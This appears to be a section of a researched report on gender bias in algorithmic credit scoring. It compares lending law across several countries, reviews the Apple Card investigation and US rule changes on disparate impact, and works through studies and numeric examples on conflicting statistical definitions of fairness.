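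European law makes it easier for lenders to collect data on gender than to use it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, places its tightest limits on special categories of data such as health and ethnic origin. Sex isn't one of them, so lenders may record it if they have a lawful reason and collect no more data than they need. A 2004 directive bans sex discrimination in the supply of goods and services, which generally prevents lenders from using gender in individual lending decisions. Singapore allows both collection and use. Under its central bank's 2018 principles for AI in finance, firms should justify any personal attribute they put into a model, but the principles are guidance, and firms largely judge their own justifications.

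India's central bank tells lenders not to discriminate by sex, caste or religion. It also restricts which phone data lending apps can take, and requires the customer's consent. These rules don't ban lenders from asking about gender, as American rules do, so the Indian co-founder who told Smith that his company doesn't collect gender data seems to have done more than the law required. In Kenya, the Data Protection Act of 2019 lists sex as sensitive personal data, which lenders must handle with extra care. But Kenyan companies already use gender to verify customers' identities, so the main obstacle to checking for discrimination there is probably that nobody requires lenders to compare their results for women and men.

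### What a claim against a neutral rule requires

Under the traditional test for disparate impact in the United States, Coots and colleagues explain, the person suing must first identify a specific practice and show that it produces a statistically significant gap between groups. The lender must then show that the practice is necessary for a legitimate purpose. In credit cases, courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification and have rejected the argument that market forces explain the gap. Under that test, a lender would have had trouble defending itself if it ranked women lower because they brought in less revenue, or charged them more because they accepted higher prices.

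The usual measure of the gap is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. If a lender approves 40% of women and 60% of men, the ratio is 0.67. A low ratio could reflect a real difference in risk, and a ratio near 1 can also be misleading. With a single cut-off, TymeBank's gender-blind scorecard would have produced a ratio of almost exactly 1, even though the women it approved were safer borrowers than the men. A claim based on approval rates would therefore have failed at the outset.

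American law also makes this error harder to fix. Coots and colleagues showed that adding gender and race to the platform's model would correct its predictions, but they note that doing so would violate fair lending laws. A lender could therefore face a disparate-impact claim over a gap that the law bars it from closing in the most direct way. It could still look for different features or rebalance its training records, but this would probably reduce profit or accuracy.

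The European directive covers indirect discrimination, meaning a neutral rule that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. Once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the lender must prove there was none, for instance by showing that the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Kenya's constitution also prohibits indirect discrimination by sex, and applies the ban to private parties as well as the state. So, at least on paper, a Kenyan borrower has a broader claim than an American borrower.

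| Place | Recording gender for a personal loan | Claim against a neutral rule | Who can inspect the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Banned, except for a self-test | Disputed under federal credit law, possible under some state laws | Federal and state regulators |
| European Union | Allowed for a lawful purpose | Yes | Financial and data protection authorities |
| Singapore | Allowed, as is using it with a justification | No general law on sex discrimination in lending | Central bank |
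| India | No general ban | The central bank's code bars sex discrimination but doesn't spell out neutral rules | Central bank |
| Kenya | Allowed, as sensitive data | Yes, under the constitution | Central bank and data protection commissioner |

Borrowers and researchers have no general right in any of these places to see a personal lender's results for women and men. They depend on a regulator that has the power to examine those results and a reason to do so.

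### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent couldn't explain the difference. One of Apple's co-founders replied that he and his wife had a similar experience. Goldman Sachs, which made the card's lending decisions, answered that it didn't know applicants' gender or marital status when they applied. AppleInsider's *Goldman Sachs cleared of Apple Card discrimination claims* reports that the bank insisted the limits reflected creditworthiness.

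For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services read several thousand pages of company records, interviewed people who had complained, and obtained data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the card's launch in August 2019 to the first complaints. The Department used regression, which estimates how much an outcome differs between two groups after allowing for other characteristics, and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics got similar results. It found no evidence of deliberate discrimination and no unlawful disparate impact.

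The Department also asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained. The bank could do so every time, citing factors such as income, debt, missed payments and credit score. Couples who thought of their finances as shared often had quite different credit records. For example, only one spouse might be named on the mortgage, or one might have several credit cards and the other just one.

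The Department did criticize how the companies had treated customers. The companies had rushed to launch the card by a set date and weren't prepared for applicants to be surprised by the terms they were offered. Customers had to wait six months to appeal a credit limit, and federal law requires a lender to give reasons only when it refuses credit, so someone with a very low limit had no right to an explanation. Once the complaints became public, the bank dropped the waiting period. Within days it also raised both wives' limits to match their husbands'. The bank may have decided that the women deserved more credit, or it may have wanted to end the publicity.

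Goldman's first answer fits the paradox. The bank cited its ignorance of applicants' gender as a reason to believe it had treated women fairly, but a model that isn't given gender can still misjudge women. However, the investigation, by an outside body with legal powers, also found that the bank had a program to make sure its model neither used prohibited characteristics nor produced disparate impacts, so its staff hadn't simply assumed that a blind model was fair. The investigation found no violation.

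However, that check could miss a model that overstates women's risk. Coots and colleagues point out that if a model doesn't use gender, an audit that adjusts for everything the model does use will correctly find that gender has no effect of its own. In the earlier example, 1,000 people have identical records, but the 200 women have a 5% risk of default and the 800 men a 10% risk. A bank that offered each of them a $3,000 limit would pass a regression test, even though it had overstated the women's risk. To catch the error, the Department would have had to compare men's and women's repayments. It couldn't have done so in November 2019, when the oldest accounts were about three months old, but by 2021 there was more than a year of payments to examine. The report doesn't describe such a comparison or explain how the Department established the sex of applicants whose gender the bank said it didn't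 know.

The regression also took the differences between spouses' credit records as given. If mortgages more often name husbands, wives will tend to have thinner records and lower limits. The Department acknowledged that credit scores can carry past discrimination forward even when lenders obey the law, and it called for stronger and more modern rules. So the investigation is good evidence that the bank didn't treat women worse than men with the same records, but much weaker evidence that the model predicted women's risk correctly.

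The complaints depended on an unusual situation in which two married couples with shared finances could compare their offers and had large audiences online. A trader in Nairobi who is offered $20 has no man with the same phone data to compare herself with.

### The 2019 proposal on housing loans

In August 2019, while Apple was launching its card, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed new rules to make claims against models harder to win. The rules were for disparate-impact cases under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, rentals and home insurance. They would have given a company accused over its model three possible defenses.

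The lender could list the model's inputs and show that none was a close substitute for a protected characteristic, and that the model predicted risk or served a similar valid aim. Alternatively, it could show that a recognized outside firm that set the industry's standard had produced the model, and that the lender was using it as the firm intended. A third option was for a neutral expert to certify that the model was statistically sound, predicted risk accurately and didn't rely on close substitutes for protected characteristics.

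A defense based on inputs would have protected some of the worst models for women. In the example of 1,000 identical borrowers, the model whose features revealed nothing about gender overstated women's risk the most, yet a lender using it could have raised this defense most easily. When the features revealed gender 90% of the time, 180 of the 200 women got loans, but the lender's defense might have failed.

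The expert's certificate could have missed the same error. The proposal borrowed its wording from the 1970s category of "demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring systems, and an expert who checked accuracy only for borrowers in general would have found nothing wrong. Under the defense based on an outside supplier, a borrower would have had to pursue a company that had never dealt with her. That defense still has some merit, because a small lender can't rebuild a score it buys, and a supplier who corrected the score would correct it for every lender that used it.

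The department dropped these three defenses from the final version in September 2020, but kept a broader one for practices that predict risk. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the new rule the following month, before it took effect, and in 2023 the department restored its 2013 standard. In January 2026 it proposed to delete its disparate-impact regulations and leave the subject to the courts. Disparate-impact claims about housing loans don't depend entirely on those regulations, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows such claims.

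### American rules since July 2026

The Supreme Court has never settled the same question for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers personal loans. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules as far as the law allows, and listing this Act among those to review. A year later the CFPB rewrote Regulation B. KPMG (2026), in a note for its clients, says the change carries out presidential orders.

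The new version of Regulation B removes the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could violate the regulation because of its effects, and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognize disparate impact. The CFPB reasons that the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" sex concerns why a lender acted, not the effects. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026.

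Two nonprofits and two companies sued over the rule in May. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) identifies the companies as BLDS, which does statistical analysis for lenders and governments, and SolasAI, a software developer. Both companies presumably have a commercial interest in lenders continuing to test their models, but that doesn't make their legal argument wrong. The complaint, National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), argues that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent practice by Congress, regulators and courts. In a separate statement, the National Fair Housing Alliance warned that the change increases the risk from lenders' algorithms.

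The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so lenders are working under the new version. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. It predicts that the losing side will appeal and that the dispute will probably reach the Supreme Court. It adds that the Court's conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB, because the Act lacks the language that usually supports disparate-impact claims.

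The new rule may also limit what data lenders can collect. Lenders can ask about sex for a self-test only if the test is designed to measure compliance with the Act or the regulation. If neither covers unintended effects, a study of whether a gender-blind model overstates women's risk arguably isn't a test of compliance, and a cautious lawyer might advise against asking. Even if asking remained legal, the lender could find the error, decide that it broke no federal rule and leave it uncorrected.

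Special purpose credit programs let lenders offer loans to a group that has had trouble getting credit, and collect the information needed to decide who qualifies. The CFPB's revised rule stops for-profit lenders from defining that group by sex, so they have also lost this way to help women openly.

Lenders still have reasons to test their models. Courts don't have to accept the CFPB's reading of the Act, a later government could reverse it, and borrowers generally have five years to sue. State law is a more immediate reason. In July 2025 Massachusetts's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. She alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which worked against Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company hadn't tested its models for disparate impact. She also alleged that Earnest automatically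 refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest agreed to set up a system for overseeing and testing its models and to report to the state.

The case wasn't about gender, and it was settled without a court ruling on the allegations. It is relevant because the attorney general treated the lack of testing as a failure in itself, so the company couldn't use its ignorance as a defense. In December 2025 New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rules, which cover automated decisions in lending. A lender that operates nationally may find it simplest to test everywhere. But the federal protection for self-tests doesn't apply to a lawsuit brought only under state law, so the protection is weakest in the states where a claim is most likely to succeed.

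These changes offer a way to test Smith's explanation. Black and colleagues found teams testing for discrimination at every regulated lender whose staff they interviewed. If those teams shrink now that federal regulators no longer ask about disparate impact, the lenders were probably checking because they had to. If lenders keep the teams in states without their own disparate-impact law, managers probably see some value in the results and aren't just trusting the model.

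### European duties to look for bias

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require checks on lending models. It classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless the software is used to detect fraud. Developers of high-risk credit software will have to examine their training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. Lenders will have to assess the software's impact on fundamental rights before using it. The Act also allows developers to process especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

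These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the Parliament and the member states' governments later backed delaying them until December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

The EU Fundamental Rights Agency's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives some idea of how ready companies are. It draws on 38 interviews with developers, users and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. None of the developers or users interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Most concentrated on data protection, technical problems and business risks, although some looked for bias. Many relied on a person to oversee the system, which is little help with an averaging error.

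The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits, but not credit. They took place in 2024 and early 2025, before the duties applied and when many interviewees were waiting for guidance. Their accounts match Smith's finding that few companies check, but suggest a different cause. The interviewees knew more about discrimination by AI than those the agency had interviewed for a 2020 report, but they didn't know how to assess it. Like the Californian technology officer who wanted a formula for fairness, they may have lacked a method for checking more than they lacked doubts about AI.

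The agency also worries about who will do the checking. Most developers of high-risk systems will certify their own compliance, and lenders can carry out their own rights assessments without having to publish the full results. Equality bodies and similar public institutions will be able to demand documents and, in some cases, request technical tests, but the agency doubts that they have enough staff and money. A company that believes its model is objective could fill in the forms in good faith and find no discrimination. The assessment would be little use against that belief unless it included repayment figures for women and men.

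These duties may not apply to some models at all. The FRA warns that developers could read the Act's definition of an AI system as excluding simpler methods such as logistic regression, which many lenders use. In the simulation by Kelley and colleagues, these traditional models discriminated more than machine learning models did. Excluding them would exempt the models most in need of a check, and might even give lenders a reason to keep old scorecards.

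EU law also gives borrowers rights. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company producing credit scores is making an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score, so the GDPR's safeguards apply. In a 2025 case about an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract, the court held that people can demand an understandable explanation of how a company used their data to reach such a decision. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must show them to a court or regulator, which decides how much to disclose. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from November 20, 2026, gives borrowers a right to ask for an explanation and a human review of an automated assessment, even for very small loans.

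An explanation can reveal a wrong income figure or somebody else's debt, but not that a correct figure means something different for women. If a lender truthfully told a woman that it had marked her down for having fourteen finance apps, and that it does the same to men, she would have no way of knowing that women with fourteen apps repay better than men with fourteen. She would need repayment results for the whole group, which an individual right to an explanation doesn't include.

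### The case for not asking

In the United States, rules that keep gender out of lending ended the open discrimination that women faced before 1974. According to the New York regulator's report, credit managers at the time even held the prospect of children against women. A lender that doesn't know an applicant's gender can't easily return to such discrimination.

A blindness rule is also easy to enforce. An examiner can read the application form and the model's list of variables and see within an hour whether either mentions sex. A check on accuracy requires hundreds of loans to women near the cut-off, months of repayments, and a statistician to defend the result when the lender disputes it. A regulator with a small staff and many lending apps to supervise may do more good by enforcing a simple rule than by adopting a better one it lacks the staff to enforce.

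Privacy is another reason not to collect gender, since a company can't leak, sell or misuse information it never collected. People may have good reasons for not telling a lender their gender, particularly if the gender on their documents doesn't match how they live. Where lenders already take contacts and locations from customers' phones, borrowers may not want to trust them with more data.

Critics of the American ban on asking about gender told GAO that lenders who meet their customers know their gender anyway. That argument is weaker for an app, because its developers never meet the trader in Nairobi. A ban on asking could keep her gender from them, at least until the model infers it from her phone data.

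But most of these advantages come from banning the *use* of gender, which doesn't require a ban on recording it. American mortgage lenders must ask about sex but may not base decisions on it. Automation makes that ban easier to enforce than it was in 2003, because an examiner can check whether a gender field goes into a model but could never check what a loan officer was thinking. A dishonest lender could still evade the ban by using the recorded data to find proxies that work against women, then feeding only the proxies to the model.

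Only the privacy argument applies to recording itself. A lender could reduce the risk by asking only after deciding on the application, and by storing the answers where the model's builders can't reach them. GAO also considered requiring lenders to send such data only to regulators. That would cost less than public reporting, but researchers and borrowers would still have to trust the regulator's account of the figures.

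## Whether a more accurate or less biased machine is fair enough

A lender that recorded gender and found that women were getting fewer or smaller loans would still have two good replies to its critics. It could say that its model treats women better than loan officers do, or that its scores are accurate, so women with low scores really are less likely to repay. Testing the first reply requires measuring how loan officers treat women.

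### How loan officers treat women

Researchers often study hiring discrimination by sending employers invented applications that differ only in the name. Banks would detect invented applicants because they check identities with a credit bureau, so for *Bad Taste*, Montoya, Parrado and colleagues (2020) recruited 404 real people in Chile, aged 25 to 35. The women and men had similar incomes, debts, education and credit histories. The researchers randomly assigned each person four loan requests, for between $1,500 and $13,500, to email to randomly chosen loan officers.

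Officers approved women's requests 18.3% less often than men's. The gap was as large as the one between borrowers in the fourth and seventh tenths of the income distribution. It came mostly from officers whom earlier tests had identified as favoring men. These officers approved women 54% less often, while the others didn't discriminate against women. The bias also cost the banks about $1,785 in lost earnings on the typical request refused because of it.

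Half of the officers received a message saying that, according to official statistics, women repay better than men. In the final version of the study, Montoya, Parrado and colleagues (2026) report that biased officers changed their beliefs but kept discriminating as before. This strengthens the lenders' first reply, since engineers can at least retrain a model that underrates women.

Human bias doesn't always show up in approval rates. In *Discriminatory Lending*, Brock and De Haas (2023) showed real business loan applications to 334 Turkish loan officers and randomly varied the applicant's gender. The officers approved women and men equally often, but they were 26% more likely to require a woman to have a guarantor, someone who promises to pay if the borrower doesn't. A woman who couldn't find one would get no loan, even though the officer had approved her. According to a summary from the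 Economic Research Forum (2019), the difference was concentrated among young, inexperienced and gender-biased officers. No real loans depended on these decisions, so officers may behave differently at work.

*Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?* (Jung, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 720 loan officers from 29 microfinance lenders in Egypt. The officers approved the same application 6.2% more often when it had a man's name. The applications came from past loans, so Jung could check how each loan had turned out. The gap was 14.7% for loans that had defaulted and only 1.2% for loans that had been repaid. The officers were mostly generous to weak male applicants and treated good applicants of both sexes almost alike. A model that removed this bias would refuse more men without lending much more to women.

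### What changes when a machine decides

The most direct comparison of how people and machines treat women in lending comes from Peru. Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega (2026), in *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?*, studied a large bank that gave small-business owners a psychometric test when they applied for loans in 2012 and 2013. Anyone who scored above a threshold automatically got an offer, and the score determined the amount. Applicants below the threshold went to a loan officer, who visited the business and had more say over the amount. Applicants just above and just below the threshold were otherwise much alike, so if women did worse than men only below it, the loan officers would be the likely cause.

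Below the threshold, women got offers as often as men, but after adjusting for differences such as business size, they were 18% less likely to take out a loan, and the amounts they borrowed were 61% smaller. Above the threshold there was no clear gap, and automatic approval didn't seem to lead to more defaults. Arraiz and colleagues infer that officers were offering women worse terms.

The result supports the lenders, but it has limits. The main measure of borrowing included loans from other institutions, so the bank's own officers may not explain the whole gap. The sample was also small, with 1,883 applicants and fewer near the threshold, so the study could have missed a moderate gap above it. Finally, the bank's rule relied on tests of personality, intelligence and integrity, and a model that learns from phone data might treat women differently.

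At a lender in Asia, a machine would have been less biased than the human evaluators, but the correction would have helped men, because the evaluators favored women. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, studied this company, whose loans averaged about $450 and lasted one to eight months, which makes them more like phone loans than most of the loans in these studies. For one month the company had approved everyone, so the researchers could see whether people the evaluators would have refused repaid their loans. In simulations, among applicants who would repay, the evaluators' approval rate was 9.7 percentage points higher for women than for men. A machine-learning model trained on the loans the evaluators approved cut this gap to 7.5 points.

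Many lenders use software to advise loan officers, who still make the decisions. In a second round of the Egyptian experiment, Jung gave some officers recommendations from an AI system, and they became better at telling good loans from bad ones. Some could also discuss the recommendation with a chatbot. When the system wrongly advised approval, these officers were more likely to follow the advice if the application had a man's name. The advice was the same for both names, so the bias came from how the officers used it.

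A machine can also make existing discrimination worse if its owner gives it the wrong aim. The University of Bath's *AI lending will make finance deals even more unfair for women* describes a study of more than 50,000 Canadian car loans that found discrimination against women in existing lending. The researchers then simulated using AI to set the commissions of the salespeople who arrange the loans, and found that this could raise profits by up to 8%, but at women's expense. With a fairness constraint, the AI could still raise profits by up to 4%.

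The most quoted figure in favor of machines, that algorithms discriminate about 40% less than face-to-face lenders, concerns race and ethnicity. It comes from a 2019 working paper by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, which compared the interest rates that Black and Latino borrowers paid on American mortgages with the rates other, equally risky borrowers paid. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* reports that face-to-face lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than other applicants, while algorithmic lenders rejected them no more often.

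The journal version's findings are less favorable to machines. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) found that racial gaps in interest rates were similar at fintech and other lenders for mortgages sold to the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Fintech lenders had smaller gaps only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, also studied race. They found that differences in credit scores, debts and other risk factors explained most of the gap in mortgage refusals. After allowing for these, lenders still refused minority applicants 1 to 2 percentage points more often, and risk factors missing from the data explained at least part of that. Their earlier working paper (2024) compares this with a gap of about 8 points in a study of the early 1990s. They found no clear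 evidence that discrimination was lower at fintech lenders. If regulation and automated advice have already removed most of the bias at ordinary lenders, a fully automated lender can reduce it only a little further.

These mortgage results are not evidence about women. Coots and colleagues found that the personal-loan platform they audited overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk, so a model's treatment of one group is weak evidence of how it treats another.

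The comparison with loan officers also matters less for the trader in Nairobi, because no bank would pay someone to assess a $20 loan. If the app refuses her, she probably has to ask a relative or a moneylender. Lenders can fairly say that a flawed model is better for her than no lender at all. That is a reason to offer the app, but it doesn't excuse leaving in an error that the lender could find and fix.

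### What borrowers gain and lose

In her survey of a Kenyan lender's customers, Smith found that both women and men reported benefits from the loans. She had expected women to report more, because they previously had less access to credit. The effects on hopefulness, financial decision-making and sense of control over money were larger for self-employed women. These are customers' own judgments, and people who never got the app, or who deleted it after a bad experience, had less chance to give theirs.

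Trials that approve loans at random give stronger evidence. In the Nigerian trial described earlier, digital loans improved people's well-being but didn't greatly change their finances. So a woman whom a model wrongly refuses probably loses something, though one small loan is unlikely to change her finances much.

A borrower could be worse off with a loan she can't repay than with no loan. When a borrower missed a payment, the Asian company that Hu and colleagues studied charged her a penalty and sent reminders to her and her contacts. After 90 days, it banned her from borrowing again and reported her to a government credit register and a blacklist shared with other lenders. In Egypt, the men whom loan officers favored often got loans that would go bad, so the favor may have harmed them.

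### Accuracy as a definition of fairness

The second reply centers on the danger of lending too much. A chief executive in California trained in machine learning told Smith that a model is biased if it is consistently wrong about a group in the same direction. Women in his company's markets have less money on average than men, so in his view they should get lower scores, even though those scores reflect inequality. He thought lending was a bad way to correct that inequality, because people who can't repay end up worse off.

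His definition is clear and demanding, since lenders can show that they meet it only by checking their predictions for women separately. The American platform would fail his test.

His conclusion about women's scores doesn't follow from their incomes alone. A score should reflect how likely someone is to repay a particular loan, and Smith's interviewees generally said that women repay better than men. If women who apply have lower incomes but default less often, an accurate model should usually give them better scores for a loan of the same size, though their incomes might still justify lower borrowing limits. The executive could answer that only unusually careful women apply, but then an accurate model's scores should reflect that care.

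### Why the fairness criteria conflict

Accuracy is one of several statistical definitions of fairness. Under statistical parity, a lender approves the same share of women and men. Under equal opportunity, it approves women who would repay at the same rate as men who would repay. Equalized odds also requires equal approval rates for women and men who would default. Calibration requires that among applicants with a 10% risk score, 10% of the women and 10% of the men would default.

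None of the people Smith interviewed defined fairness as parity. One manager pointed out that if her company approved women in India more often than men, this wouldn't prove bias against men. Smith doesn't ask for equal numbers of loans either, so their disagreement is about the other criteria.

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for the same loan, and a model correctly sorts them into two groups, one with a 10% risk of default and one with a 40% risk. The safer group includes 500 of the women and 800 of the men. The lender approves only that group.

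| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 250 | 160 |
| Applicants who would repay | 750 | 840 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 450 (60%) | 720 (86%) |
| Would default and get a loan | 50 (20%) | 80 (50%) |
| Default rate among those approved | 10% | 10% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, and the lender uses the same cut-off for everyone. Yet among applicants who would have repaid, it refuses 40% of the women and only 14% of the men. The executive would call this model fair, but a woman in that group could reasonably complain that her chance of a loan was much lower than a man's.

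The lender can't remove the conflict by adjusting the cut-offs. If it approves the same share *t* of the people who would repay in each group, and the same share *f* of those who would default, then

odds of default among approved applicants = odds of default among all applicants × *f* / *t*

If error rates are equal for women and men, approval changes both groups' odds of default by the same factor, so any relative difference in those odds before approval remains afterward. Here the odds of default are 250 to 750 for women and 160 to 840 for men, so the women's odds are 1.75 times as high. With equal error rates, the approved women's odds would also be 1.75 times the approved men's, and approval would indicate a different risk of default for each group. The same kind of conflict affects the scores themselves unless the groups default equally often or the model predicts perfectly.

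Pursuing equal opportunity alone would also have drawbacks. To approve 86% of the women who would repay, the lender would have to lend to about 321 women from the riskier group, and about 129 of them would default. It could instead refuse 240 of the safer men, but that would help no woman. If women were the safer group overall, as Smith's interviewees said, a calibrated model would instead wrongly refuse a larger share of the good male borrowers than of the good female borrowers.

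A similar conflict appears in real loans. In *Crowds, Lending, Machine, and Bias*, Fu, Huang and Singh (2020) trained a model on loans made in 2007 and 2008 through Prosper, an American website where investors fund individual borrowers. The model predicted defaults better than the investors did, and it gave more chances to people with low credit scores, short credit histories or no home of their own. The data didn't include gender, so the researchers compared borrowers in occupations that were more than 75% female with those in occupations less than 25% female.

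The model would have funded 60% of borrowers in female occupations and 75% of those in male occupations. Among borrowers who repaid, it would have funded 71% and 81%. These gaps look like bias against women. The published rates also imply that about 38% of borrowers in female occupations defaulted, compared with 27% in male ones, and that among those the model would have funded, about 27% and 21% defaulted. So the model would have refused a larger share of the borrowers in female occupations who repaid, even though those it accepted were riskier on average.

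Fu and colleagues then transformed the model's inputs so that they no longer revealed which group a borrower belonged to. The model funded 69% of each group and nearly equal shares of those who repaid, and its accuracy fell by only about 2%. But the implied default rates among funded borrowers moved further apart, to about 30% and 19%. Whether this was an improvement depends on how much borrowers who would repay lose by being refused, and how much those who would default suffer by being approved. The study can't settle that. Occupation is also only a rough substitute for gender.

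### How loan terms can make a prediction come true

Smith replies to the executive that accuracy depends partly on the lender's own choices, including the target and the terms of the loan.

Suppose the trader in Nairobi can save 90 cents a day. If she borrows $20 and owes $23 after 30 days, she needs to save about 77 cents a day, so she can repay. If the lender considers her risky and asks for $24 after 21 days, she needs $1.14 a day and will default. The lender's records will show that it was right about her, although she would have repaid on the easier terms. If it treats all similar women this way, its scores can be perfectly calibrated for women even though its own terms helped cause the defaults.

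Huang found that reminders can also affect repayment, but the example of the trader doesn't show how often lenders cause the defaults they predict. A lender could find out by randomly giving some customers with the same score longer to pay. If 25% default on the usual terms and 10% default with more time, most of the predicted risk came from the terms. If both groups default at 25%, the score was measuring something about the customers that more time couldn't fix.

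The executive's warning still applies to some people. If the trader could save only 40 cents a day, she would have $12 after a month and couldn't repay a $23 debt, even without prejudice or harsh terms. She might manage a smaller or longer loan, but the lender would have to decide whether it was worth the cost.

### Letting borrowers define fairness

Smith proposes instead that the people a lending model affects should help decide what fairness means for it, and that anyone judging the results should ask whether the model reduces or repeats past exclusion. She calls the second standard equity. It requires equal access to opportunity for women and men, but not identical results.

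Many of her recommendations would change the loan or the service around it. She suggests more flexible repayment schedules, savings tools, financial education and access through basic phones. These ideas are her best answer to the fear of lending people more than they can repay, because they could make more women able to repay without lenders having to pretend that they already are.

She would also remove features that predict repayment mainly because they reflect inequality, such as formal employment when someone applies for a $20 loan. This is riskier, because a feature that predicts repayment can also help the lender recognize women who will repay. A lender should test the model without the feature before assuming women will benefit.

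Smith's precedent for shared decision-making is the system that ranks American patients waiting for a kidney. Patients, surgeons, data scientists and public officials debated who should have priority, and their moral choices became part of the algorithm. A lending app could hold similar discussions, but Smith admits that they take time and money and that borrowers may want things that reduce profits. She thinks nonprofits may be better placed to run the discussions, or even to build the models.

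Smith also recognizes that the two parts of her proposal can conflict. Suppose one version of an app would lend to 750 men and 250 women, and another would lend to 450 of each. The first makes 100 more loans, while the second reaches 200 more women and 300 fewer men. A community might well choose the first because it helps more people, and several of the lenders Smith interviewed think the same way. She would want the community's view to count but would still judge the result by equity.

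That leaves open who decides when the community's choice conflicts with equity. If equity always takes priority, the community is only advising, but if the community always has the final say, its decision can preserve the exclusion that Smith wants to end. The community's choice also depends on whom the organizers invite. A meeting of current customers in India would be mostly men and would leave out the women who were refused a loan or have no phone. Including those women might change the choice, but they wouldn't necessarily prefer equal access. A woman might reasonably favor the version that gave her household the best chance of a loan, even if her husband received it.
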